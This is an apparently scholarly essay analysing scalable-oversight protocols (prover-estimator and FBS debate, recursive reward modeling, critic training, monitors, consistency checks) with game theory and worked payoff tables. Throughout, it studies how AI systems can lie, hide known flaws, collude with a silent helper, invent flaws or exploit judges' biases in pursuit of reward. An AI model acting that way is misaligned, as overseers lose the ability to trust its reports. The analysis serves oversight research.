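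### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability, and Alice chooses which subclaim they debate next. In earlier protocols Bob made that choice, and he lost to obfuscated arguments because he did not know which subclaim to choose.

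Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability then gives a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round has five steps:

1. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims. Both sides know the rule for combining the answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are".
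3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He may link them, for example by stating that exactly one subclaim is false.
4. Random draws from Bob's probabilities give each subclaim a yes or a no, and the rule turns these into a result for the current claim, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the round. "Too high" reverses the sign, and "about right" pays nothing.
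5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the next current claim.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draws. The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob, and the stake grows by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose a claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of only 0.2, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob rates the subclaims honestly, the result is almost certainly 1, and Alice gains 0.8 of the stake. To avoid this, he has to rate the subclaims so low that the result is 1 only 20% of the time. Alice then gains nothing on average, but Bob has underrated at least one true subclaim, and she can pick it. He then faces the same choice at a higher stake. In the last round, a person supplies the answer, so he can no longer avoid the loss.

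The growing stakes ensure that this late gain outweighs anything Alice lost earlier. With stakes of 1, 20 and 400, she can lose at most 21 in the first two rounds, but she gains 80 in the third by catching Bob in an error of only 0.2.

### How Bob can win without finding the flaw

Now suppose Alice is lying when she says that a huge number N is prime. In her obfuscated argument, she divides the numbers up to the square root of N into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. If N is the product of two primes, exactly one of her 1,000 claims is false. Bob knows this but cannot find the false one.

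He doesn't need to find it. He gives the main claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one interval contains a factor, and that each interval is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 99.9%, but the probability that all of them are true is 0, which matches his answer about N. If Alice picks an interval at random and says his 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. If she says it is too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero.

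If Alice did know where the factor was, she could pick that interval, say "too high", and collect almost the whole stake by exposing her own lie. Bob therefore has to know whatever Alice knows. A reader raised this case in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the protocol. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could steer arguments in ways Bob cannot defend against.

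In the prime example, Bob can work out sensible probabilities by symmetry. For other arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities exist. They require that Alice cannot tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. Any test she could carry out must give an average result on the true answers that differs by less than a small number δ from its average result on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.

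The proof builds such a Bob by repeated correction. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If one of Alice's tests can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates, and he repeats this until no such test remains. With q subclaims, this takes on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections. The resulting Bob is a program that repeats these corrections for each new set of subclaims, and each correction calls Alice's strategy.

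This Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. He guards against her tests, and his probabilities are right on average only over the subclaims she tends to produce. An Alice who divides claims differently might catch him out, so the theorem has Alice commit to a strategy first, with Bob as the follower.

The construction shows only that a good Bob exists. Nobody could carry it out, because each correction uses the true answers to the subclaims, so training would have to find Bob some other way. The size of the program in the 2025 proof also grows with 2^(2q), which is about a million for 10 subclaims and about a trillion for 20, so Alice can use only a few subclaims in each round.

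### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set the rewards so that an honest Alice can count on about 1/n, where n is the length of the question in bits. Their completeness result applies when the question has a stable decomposition and Alice can answer the subclaims. A decomposition is stable, roughly, if small errors about the subclaims have limited effect on the conclusion. On such questions, an honest Alice's expected reward is at least (1 − ε)/n against every Bob, however much computing power he has.

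Their soundness result covers any Alice at all. For each of her strategies, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who holds her average reward to at most

P/n + η

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. This bound doesn't require stability. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it does not help a dishonest one.

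The equilibrium theorem follows from comparing the two results. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy that gives wrong answers to a share γ of the questions. Bob's best reply leaves her with at most about (1 − γ)/n, whereas committing to honesty would get her about (1 − ε)/n. In equilibrium she has no better commitment available, so γ cannot be much larger than ε. Several approximations loosen this bound. In the 2025 version, Alice is right with probability above 1 − 4ε in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads. The corrected version gives 1 − 5ε, so with ε = 0.01 she is right on more than 95% of questions.

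The bound applies to the average over questions, so Alice may still earn the full reward for a particular false answer. A high reward in one debate is therefore weak evidence that her answer is true.

By the grades defined earlier, honesty gives Alice a security guarantee but isn't dominant. The argument that a sure win is dominant doesn't apply here, because honesty doesn't earn the largest possible reward. Suppose Bob is accurate about everything except one obscure topic. Alice loses at most the initial reward of 1/n by answering falsely. If the lie lets her steer the debate toward that topic, she can collect the much larger stake of a late round.

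### Stability, and how much of the problem remains

The 2026 correction changed the definition of stability. The original definition limited Bob's errors about each subclaim given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected one limits his errors about each subclaim on its own, and so allows for errors that occur together.

The difference can be large. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If Bob gives each of the 66 an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is about 1 in 5,000. But he could instead claim that there is a 39% chance that 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are all wrong, and a 61% chance that none are. Each paper still has about a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion now fails 39% of the time.

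An argument that needs every step to be right is much more fragile. If an honest proof has 1,000 steps, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He is off by only 0.001 on each step, but by 1 on the conclusion. An honest Alice can then win very little from him, so her proof loses under the protocol, just as the false argument about prime numbers does.

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, raised this limit in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading, and did not think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. The original problem was to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the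 new protocol didn't solve the original examples. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested that the result should still be significant for people who had not realized that only honest arguments were at risk.

Both points seem right to us as readers of the theorem.

Obfuscation used to let false claims win against a limited Bob. Under the new protocol, it instead makes some true claims lose, which is safer but less useful. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if one existed. Such a protocol could accept long proofs in areas where both debaters can quickly tell whether a proposed step is correct.

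### FBS debate

Chen, Li and Xun, who found and fixed the error in the 2025 paper, also designed FBS debate with Brown-Cohen (Li et al., 2026). Alice again divides the claim into subclaims, but now she answers each one yes or no. Her answers must lead to the conclusion she is defending under the agreed rule. Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

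Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Even with no idea which ones are false, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and hit a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4.

For other rules, Bob finds the right way to sample by solving a linear program, which means minimizing a sum under constraints that are themselves sums. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would overturn her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0 and solves

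minimize Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the members of every sensitive set.

The minimum is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of the 66 papers, so he gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9.

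| Alice's argument | Fewest false answers that could hide a false conclusion | Sensitivity | Bob's chance with one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers, majority needed | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 papers, majority needed | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers, majority needed | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 99 steps, all needed | 1 | 99 | 1% |

To prove that an argument's sensitivity exceeds the protocol's limit ρ, Bob can use a second form of the same linear program. He puts weights on sensitive sets so that no subclaim belongs to sets with a combined weight above 1. If the weights add up to more than ρ, the argument is too sensitive. In the example of 50 of 99 papers, each of the 50 is a sensitive set by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is 50. The best totals in the two forms are always equal, so Bob has either an objection he can prove or a sampling method that works.

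Sensitivity also measures stability in the corrected sense. If each of Bob's probabilities is off by at most e, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most the sensitivity times e. For 66 of 99 papers and errors of 0.1, this gives the 39% calculated above.

Adding evidence does not always lower the sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that, under the original definition, majority votes over enough independent evidence for each human judgment could make an argument stable. Majority votes protect against errors that occur independently, but a liar can concentrate the errors on one judgment. If an argument has ten requirements, all of which must hold, and a majority of nine pieces of evidence settles each one, a liar can hide one failed requirement by falsifying only five of the 90 pieces. The sensitivity is then 18, compared with 10 with one piece of evidence per requirement.

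### The two theorems and the lower bound

The completeness theorem of Li and colleagues covers claims for which Alice can find a decomposition with sensitivity at most ρ at every step and can answer every subclaim in it. For these claims, she wins with certainty against every Bob by answering honestly.

By the soundness theorem, if Alice answers the main question falsely and Bob samples as described, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. Correcting all the subclaims she has answered falsely at one level would overturn her conclusion, so they form a sensitive set, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights at that level add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of the false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that false answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies.

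If we round the sensitivity in the example up to 4 and run the debate for three levels, we get the earlier figures of a 1 in 64 chance per run and 293 runs for 99% certainty. Each run needs one human judgment. With 99 subclaims at every step, checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

Proofs offer no such advantage. Suppose Alice halves a 1,024-step proof ten times. Each split has a sensitivity of 2 because both halves must be correct. Bob's chance of catching a false step is then 1/2¹⁰, the same as if he picked one of the 1,024 steps at random.

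Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols cannot do much better if they treat human judgment as a black box that they can query but not inspect. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the human judgments at the bottom are all about different questions. Then for any checker who asks m of those questions, some change to the human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker needs at least 63 questions to be right 99% of the time both before and after the change, so the 293 runs of FBS debate are within a factor of five of the limit.

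Bob needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not its subject. A fixed program could do his task, which would leave Alice as the only player with decisions to make. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study protocols with a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate*. One condition those protocols rely on is that the result survives errors in a small share of the human answers, which Li and colleagues say is a special case of low sensitivity. Unlike FBS debate, where Alice can divide claims as the debate goes on, those protocols need the whole computation to be fixed in advance.

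### Is honesty dominant in FBS debate?

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is correct for Alice under the conditions of the completeness theorem, where honesty is weakly dominant because it wins with certainty against every Bob. Her incentive to be honest can still be small. In a single run with ρ = 4 and d = 3, a liar may win with probability as high as 63/64, so honesty may raise her chance of winning by only 1/64.

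If no suitable decomposition exists, honesty may not be a dominant strategy for Alice. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, which makes it true, and counting papers is the only way to argue for it. If Alice honestly says 50, Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses. If she exaggerates to 66, the argument passes the sensitivity test, and only 16 of her answers are false. In a debate with one level, she gets away with it 76% of the time.

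She could also give the wrong answer to the main question by saying that 66 papers do not support the claim. Only 49 do not, so 17 of her answers are false. Bob catches her in 17 cases out of 66, compared with 16 out of 66 when she exaggerates in favor of the right answer. On a question this close, giving the right answer lowers her chance of being caught by only 1.5 percentage points.

When Alice's answer is false, Bob's sampling rule gives him a security guarantee, but the rule isn't dominant in a single run because other strategies do better against some opponents. If Bob always checks the first paper on the list, he wins every time against an Alice who lies about that paper, while random sampling might win only a quarter of the time. He never wins against an Alice who tells the truth about that paper. If Bob knew where the lies were, he would always win.

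Repetition narrows this gap. After 293 runs, the sampling rule wins with probability at least 99%, so no other strategy can beat it by more than one percentage point. The rule is then approximately dominant with ε = 0.01, provided that Alice's main answer is false.

The soundness theorem does not apply if her main answer is true but her argument contains a lie. For example, if there are three levels with 66 papers to sample from at each step, Bob might reach any of 287,496 claims at the bottom. If only one of them is false, he has about a 0.1% chance of finding it in 293 runs, but he would win every time if he knew where it was.

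The advance over prover-estimator debate is that one rule for Bob works against every Alice, and on each question separately. This simplifies training because Bob does not have to keep adapting to Alice. It is still a security guarantee for Bob, and calling it "dominant" overstates it.

### How far the minimax theorem closes the gap

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that for every Alice there is a suitable Bob, while FBS debate makes the stronger guarantee that a single Bob is suitable for every Alice. In zero-sum games, the minimax theorem often lets us derive the stronger statement from the weaker one. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that in these games a leader's best mixed strategies are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies, though committing to a single move can hurt, as when a player announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors.

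Applying the theorem here requires a good Bob against every mixed strategy of Alice's, including one that chooses at random among many ways of dividing claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness against each fixed strategy, which is not enough. In rock, paper, scissors, every move has a winning reply, but no reply wins more often than it loses against an opponent who picks uniformly at random. If the soundness result extends to mixtures, one randomized Bob can hold every Alice to nearly the same bound.

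The minimax theorem needs no such extension to handle the questions. For a fixed Alice, soundness holds for any distribution of questions, and a distribution can be treated as the mixed strategy of an imaginary opponent who chooses the question. By the minimax theorem, there is then one randomized Bob who keeps this Alice's expected reward to at most η on every question she answers wrongly. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, describe Andrew Yao's use of the same reasoning for randomized algorithms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that some averaging is unavoidable, and this argument still averages, but over Bob's random choices instead of the questions.

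A mixed strategy in so large a game might be too big to write down. Lipton and Young prove that a player can come close to the optimum by choosing with equal probability from a list of k strategies, where

k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²).

Here c is the number of opponent strategies, and ε is the permitted loss as a fraction of the range of payoffs. The logarithm keeps the list far shorter than c, but ε has to be very small in prover-estimator debate because honesty earns only about 1/n. For questions of 100 bits, c is 2¹⁰⁰. If we allow a loss of a tenth of 1/n on a scale from −1 to 1, the list has about 139 million strategies. If the opponent can be any model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the list has about 22 quadrillion.

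Someone must also find such a list. Lipton and Young place this task among problems of the form "is there an x such that for every y …", the same form as a debate with one statement from each side. Nobody knows a fast general method for these problems. Training is a practical substitute, but it comes with no guarantee. In experiments in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), agents trained on prover-estimator games settled into degenerate strategies.

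FBS debate avoids this search by solving a much smaller game at each step. In that game, Alice chooses a sensitive set of subclaims to lie about, Bob chooses one subclaim to check, and Bob wins if it is in her set. If both play optimally, Bob wins with probability 1 divided by the sensitivity, and his sampling rule is an optimal mixed strategy. For the 99 papers, he can find this strategy by hand, since he only has to check each of the 66 with equal probability. For a rule without such symmetry, Bob may have to consider up to 2^q sets, so his calculation is certain to be quick only when q, the number of subclaims, is small.

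## Recursive reward modeling and honesty that depends on the level below

In recursive reward modeling, a user evaluates an agent with the help of another agent, which the user trained earlier on an easier task. The user hears about flaws from this helper, whereas the judge in debate hears about them from a rival who gains by exposing them. Whether honesty is the best policy for the agent under review therefore depends on whether the helper is honest.

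### Building the levels

The user trains a sequence of agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The user judges A₁ without help, and each agent then helps the user judge the next. In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a helper checks for the user whether the experiments were sound and the paper reports them accurately. Helpers could also interpret the internal workings of the agent under review.

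The user has to divide the judging into parts that cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the paper is original, for example, training may push its originality in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division and another point out what it omits.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a closely related method, iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines a simple version. A person answers questions with access to a model M, and developers train M to imitate the answers the person and M produce together. Suppose M can add two numbers. A person can then add four by asking M for two partial sums and then for their total. Once M has learned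 to do this in one step, a person with access to the new M can add sixteen.

Recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification both start from something a person can check and use each trained model to supervise the next. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. This difference affects incentives because a model that learns by imitation has an answer to copy, while a model that learns from rewards may find any behavior that the user rates highly, including a false report that the user believes.

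### The induction and what it proves

Leike and colleagues compare the safety argument to a proof by induction, in which a statement holds for the number 1 and carries over from each number to the next. For honesty, the argument has two parts:

- The user can judge A₁'s work alone, so A₁ earns the most by being honest.
- If Aₖ₋₁ helps honestly, the user can judge Aₖ's work, so Aₖ earns the most by being honest.

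It follows that every agent does best by being honest. The argument depends on three assumptions: that judging Aₖ's work with honest help is easier than doing the work, that Aₖ₋₁ is honest when it helps, and that small mistakes do not grow from level to level.

Let h be honest reporting by Aₖ and s any dishonest strategy. The second part of the induction claims that

uₖ(h, honest help) > uₖ(s, honest help).

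The induction shows that honesty at every level is a Nash equilibrium. Honesty is dominant only if it also does at least as well as s when the help is dishonest, and the induction does not cover that case.

Under ideal conditions this equilibrium is the only one. If the user can judge A₁ without help, A₁'s reward depends on no other agent, so honesty is strictly dominant for A₁. Once we rule out a dishonest A₁, honesty is the only sensible choice for A₂, and the same reasoning continues upward. This is iterated elimination of dominated strategies. A developer who trains and freezes each agent before starting on the next would follow the same order.

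There are two reasons to doubt that real training would meet these conditions. First, Leike and colleagues expect that it may make more sense in practice to train all the agents together, perhaps as copies of one model, in which case no level would stay fixed while the next one learns. Second, the user has to judge the help itself. The user can check any flaw the helper points out, but if it reports none, the user cannot tell whether the work is sound or the helper is hiding something.

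### A game between an agent and its helper

Suppose A₂ writes a report whose flaws the user cannot find alone but can confirm once somebody points them out. A₂ can write an honest report or a false one that looks more impressive. The helper can see any flaw, and either reports it or stays silent. The user's approval is worth 2 for an honest report, 3 for a false report that the user believes, and 0 for a report with a confirmed flaw. If the developer rewards both systems according to this approval, they earn the following (A₂'s reward first):

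| | Helper reports flaws | Helper stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A₂ writes an honest report | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A₂ writes a false report | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

An honest report with a helper that reports flaws is an equilibrium, because A₂ would drop from 2 to 0 by lying and the helper earns 2 whether it reports flaws or stays silent. A false report with a silent helper is also an equilibrium, because A₂ would drop from 3 to 2 by being honest and the helper would drop from 3 to 0 by reporting the flaws. Both systems earn more in the dishonest equilibrium.

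The honest equilibrium is also fragile. Silence is weakly dominant for the helper, so nothing in training keeps it reporting flaws. If it starts reporting fewer than a third of them, a false report earns A₂ more than 2 on average, so A₂ does better by lying.

In Leike and colleagues' design, the user rates the help separately from the report. Separate ratings alone do not remove the dishonest equilibrium. If the user rates a helper that finds nothing the same as one that finds a real flaw, the helper still has no reason to report flaws.

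Now suppose the developer pays the helper 1 for a flaw that the user confirms and 0 otherwise:

| | Helper reports flaws | Helper stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A₂ writes an honest report | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A₂ writes a false report | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

A₂ is now honest in every equilibrium. If it lied with any positive probability, the helper would do strictly better by reporting flaws, and A₂ would then do strictly better by being honest. The two now compete, as in debate. Honesty is still not dominant for A₂, because it earns 3 by lying if the helper is silent.

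The helper may also lose some reward each time it searches for flaws. If it loses 0.05 per search, it will stop searching when paired with an agent that never lies, which makes lying advantageous again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, the helper searches a third of the time and A₂ lies 5% of the time. Raising the reward for a confirmed flaw from 1 to 5 lowers the rate of lying to 1%.

### Is judging easier than doing?

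Leike and colleagues assume only that many tasks are easier to judge than to do. They name yes-or-no questions as an exception, since anyone who can judge whether "yes" is correct can already answer the question. They expect judging to become easier than answering if the agent must also explain its answer, but explanations can be hard to judge too, as with obfuscated arguments.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each level. Some people answered multiple-choice questions from high-school mathematics, others critiqued two of those answers and gave their own, others compared two of those critiques, and so on. Accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the next three levels. Part of the gain came from extra work, because each level builds on everything below it. A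 majority vote among direct answers, with about as much total effort as the highest level, reached 86%, so the highest level's advantage at similar effort is about 8 percentage points.

When people judged the output of an AI system, most of the benefit came at the first level. On harder mathematics questions, they were right 44% of the time when working alone, 69% when comparing answers from the model Qwen2.5-72B, 70% when comparing its critiques of those answers, and 66% one level higher. Nobody in these experiments tried to deceive anyone, so the results show how hard judging is but not whether a helper has a reason to be honest.

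For code, the evidence is mixed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI code reviewer at OpenAI that found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When they cut the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code written by AI than on code written by people. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a blog post, reports that researchers at Qwen argue it is now harder to verify that a coding agent's work matches what the user wanted than to produce the work. These findings are compatible because a reviewer can often find a bug with little computation, but to approve the work it must also know what the user wanted and be confident that no serious bug remains.

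### How errors grow

Suppose there are five levels, and each is right 95% of the time if the level below it is right. The probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The top level may sometimes be right despite a mistake lower down, so its accuracy could be higher. For all five to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time when the level below it is right.

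Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate, and suggest that ensembles of agents might reduce them. If each level takes a majority vote of three agents, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the vote is right 99.3% of the time and all five levels are right 96% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting does not correct a mistake they all make.

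Wen and colleagues found that shared mistakes usually survived. When a small model, Gemma 2 9B, compared two wrong answers, it still arrived at the right one 14% of the time. The rate fell to 5% when it compared two wrong critiques, and to 3% one level higher. The models were from 2024 and had no special training in critique, so the rates may be much higher today.

Each added level also adds a step that can fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a chain in which each trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product of the steps' success probabilities. The paper measures strength with Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win 10 games out of 11.

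We can use their formula to see when more levels help. Suppose that the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and that extra strength helps overseers and the systems they oversee equally.

| Overseer's chance against a system of equal strength | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 91% | 50% | 58% | 56% |

Smaller steps are easier, but taking more of them adds chances to fail. Extra levels help only if the task favors the overseer to begin with, and even then only up to a point. Engels and colleagues fitted their model to games between language models. With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap, they estimated a success rate of 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 51.7% for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. These estimates treat the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues note that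 dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

### Helpers as critics in current training

Developers now train AI critics on a large scale, usually with one or two levels of checking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes training a model to write mathematical proofs using three roles. A generator writes a proof, a verifier lists its flaws and scores it, and a meta-verifier checks whether those flaws are real. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on matching human experts' scores, so it could earn the full reward on a bad proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

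To prevent this, Shao and colleagues multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. The average rating on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier produced these ratings, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. A proof got full marks if repeated checks found no valid flaw, so a flawed proof can pass if the verifier never notices the flaw.

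The generator also has to assess its own proof. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 0.76 of its reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment makes up the other 0.24. Suppose the generator knows its proof has a fatal flaw that it cannot repair. If the meta-verifier gives full marks to any self-assessment that agrees with the verifier, the generator's rewards are:

| | Verifier finds the flaw | Verifier misses the flaw |
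|---|---|---|
| Generator admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Generator calls the proof complete | 0 | 1 |

Admitting the flaw gives the generator a higher expected reward only if the verifier finds such flaws more than half the time. Honesty is therefore the generator's best response only when the verifier is competent. This is the same dependence as in the induction, here with the weights used in actual training.

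*RLAC* (2025) rewards a critic for finding errors in a generator's text. The critic names one claim that it thinks is false, and an outside tool checks it. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. A generator that can write a text without errors always gets the maximum reward by doing so, which makes this strategy weakly dominant as long as the tool is right. If the generator cannot avoid errors, it does best by making ones that the critic will not pick. In tests on eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact, and training took 76,800 checks instead of 438,949.

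The contest is less reliable when the judge cannot properly confirm a flaw. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. A critic argued against each solution, and the judge voted eight times. The solver and the critic split the reward according to the votes. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver also learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy declined after the peak.

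In early trials, however, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. In the game above, such a critic is rewarded for reporting flaws that do not exist, and an honest report no longer protects the agent.

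Other ways of rewarding a critic have different weaknesses. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics became more helpful when their reward depended on how much another model improved its answer, but stayed poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. It addresses this with a two-stage training method that targets both skills. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their deployed reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit outweighed the effort of checking the comment and the risk of a false alarm. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, which suggests the comments were useful. But a lack of comments from such a reviewer may only mean that its confidence was too low. For training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend a separate, more sensitive checker.

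Most of these systems learned from correct answers, expert scores or an outside tool, and newer designs do the same. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model's comment enters the training data only if it is useful and the stronger model's revised answer is correct. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes agents that delegate subtasks and grade the results with their own criteria, but training those criteria relies on verified outcomes.

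Such an anchor seems to matter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which models criticized their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The change from round to round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round increased it again. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that every judge needs a judge until the chain reaches something like a formal proof checker or an agreed definition. In recursive reward modeling, that anchor is the user's unaided judgment of A₁. The results with critics are encouraging where a solid anchor is one or two levels away, but they provide little evidence about a long chain that rests on human judgment alone.

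### A weak monitor that sets a strong system's rewards

Bergemann and colleagues study a weak AI system that sets the rewards of a stronger one and may have a bias of its own. The user wants the action a to equal θ, a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The strong system, called the actor, sees θ but prefers the action θ + b, where b is its bias. The weak system, called the monitor, does not see θ but does observe b, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning. It prefers the action θ + w, where w is its own bias. Each player's loss is the squared distance between a and the action it prefers.

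If the monitor can choose any reward schedule, it can choose r(a) = −2(b − w)a. The actor then maximizes

−(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a,

which is largest at a = θ + w. With b = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the user's loss falls from 0.09 to 0.01. The monitor has corrected the actor's bias but put its own in its place.

To prevent this, the user commits to a menu with one schedule for each possible bias b̂. For an action a between 0 and 1, the schedule pays −2b̂a, which cancels a bias of b̂. If the monitor picks the schedule for the true b, the actor chooses θ. If the menu contained nothing else, a monitor with w = 0.1 would pick the schedule for 0.2 when the true bias is 0.3. The actor would then choose θ + 0.1, which is what the monitor wants.

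Each schedule therefore also permits one extreme action above 1 and one below 0. Bergemann and colleagues set the rewards for these actions so that the actor takes one exactly when its remaining bias pushes its preferred action below 0 or above 1. Suppose the upper extreme is 1.8 and the monitor understates the bias by 0.1. The actor chooses θ + 0.1 when θ is below 0.9, which suits the monitor, but jumps to 1.8 when θ is above 0.9. The monitor's expected loss is 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it is honest.

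Bergemann and colleagues prove that with suitable extremes, the honest schedule is the monitor's unique best choice for every b and for every w within a known bound. The actor's unique best action is then θ, except for ties that occur with probability zero. These strict preferences improve on the game between A₂ and its helper, where the helper could be indifferent between speaking and staying silent.

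Honesty is still not dominant for the monitor, because its best choice depends on how the actor responds. If the actor took 1 whenever the schedule gave it an incentive to take 1.8, understating the bias would reduce the monitor's loss to about 0.0003. The weaker system's honesty here depends on the stronger one pursuing its rewards as predicted, whereas in recursive reward modeling the stronger system's honesty depends on the weaker one.

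The proof assumes quadratic payoffs, a user who keeps to the menu, and a monitor that observes b exactly. The last assumption matters a great deal because the menu protects the user against a biased monitor but makes an inaccurate one more harmful. If an honest monitor misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.25, the actor takes the extreme action whenever θ is above 0.95, and the user's expected loss rises from 0 to 0.036. A monitor with w = 0.1 and a free choice of schedule would cause a loss of only 0.0225 with the same misreading.

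## Consistency checks and lies that agree with each other

Recursive reward modeling needs a user who can judge at least the lowest agent's work, while consistency checks are for questions where people cannot judge any single answer. A developer can check whether one model's answers to related questions obey the rules of logic and probability. The developer can also question two copies of a model separately, so that neither sees the other's replies, or mix in questions with known answers. A model that knows the truth can pass all of these checks by answering honestly, but many lies also pass unless something outside the answers ties them to the truth.

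### How checks catch incoherent forecasts

A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes from this example. People can sometimes verify that several questions are related in a way that constrains their true answers. If a model's answers violate that constraint, at least one of them is wrong, but the check does not show which.

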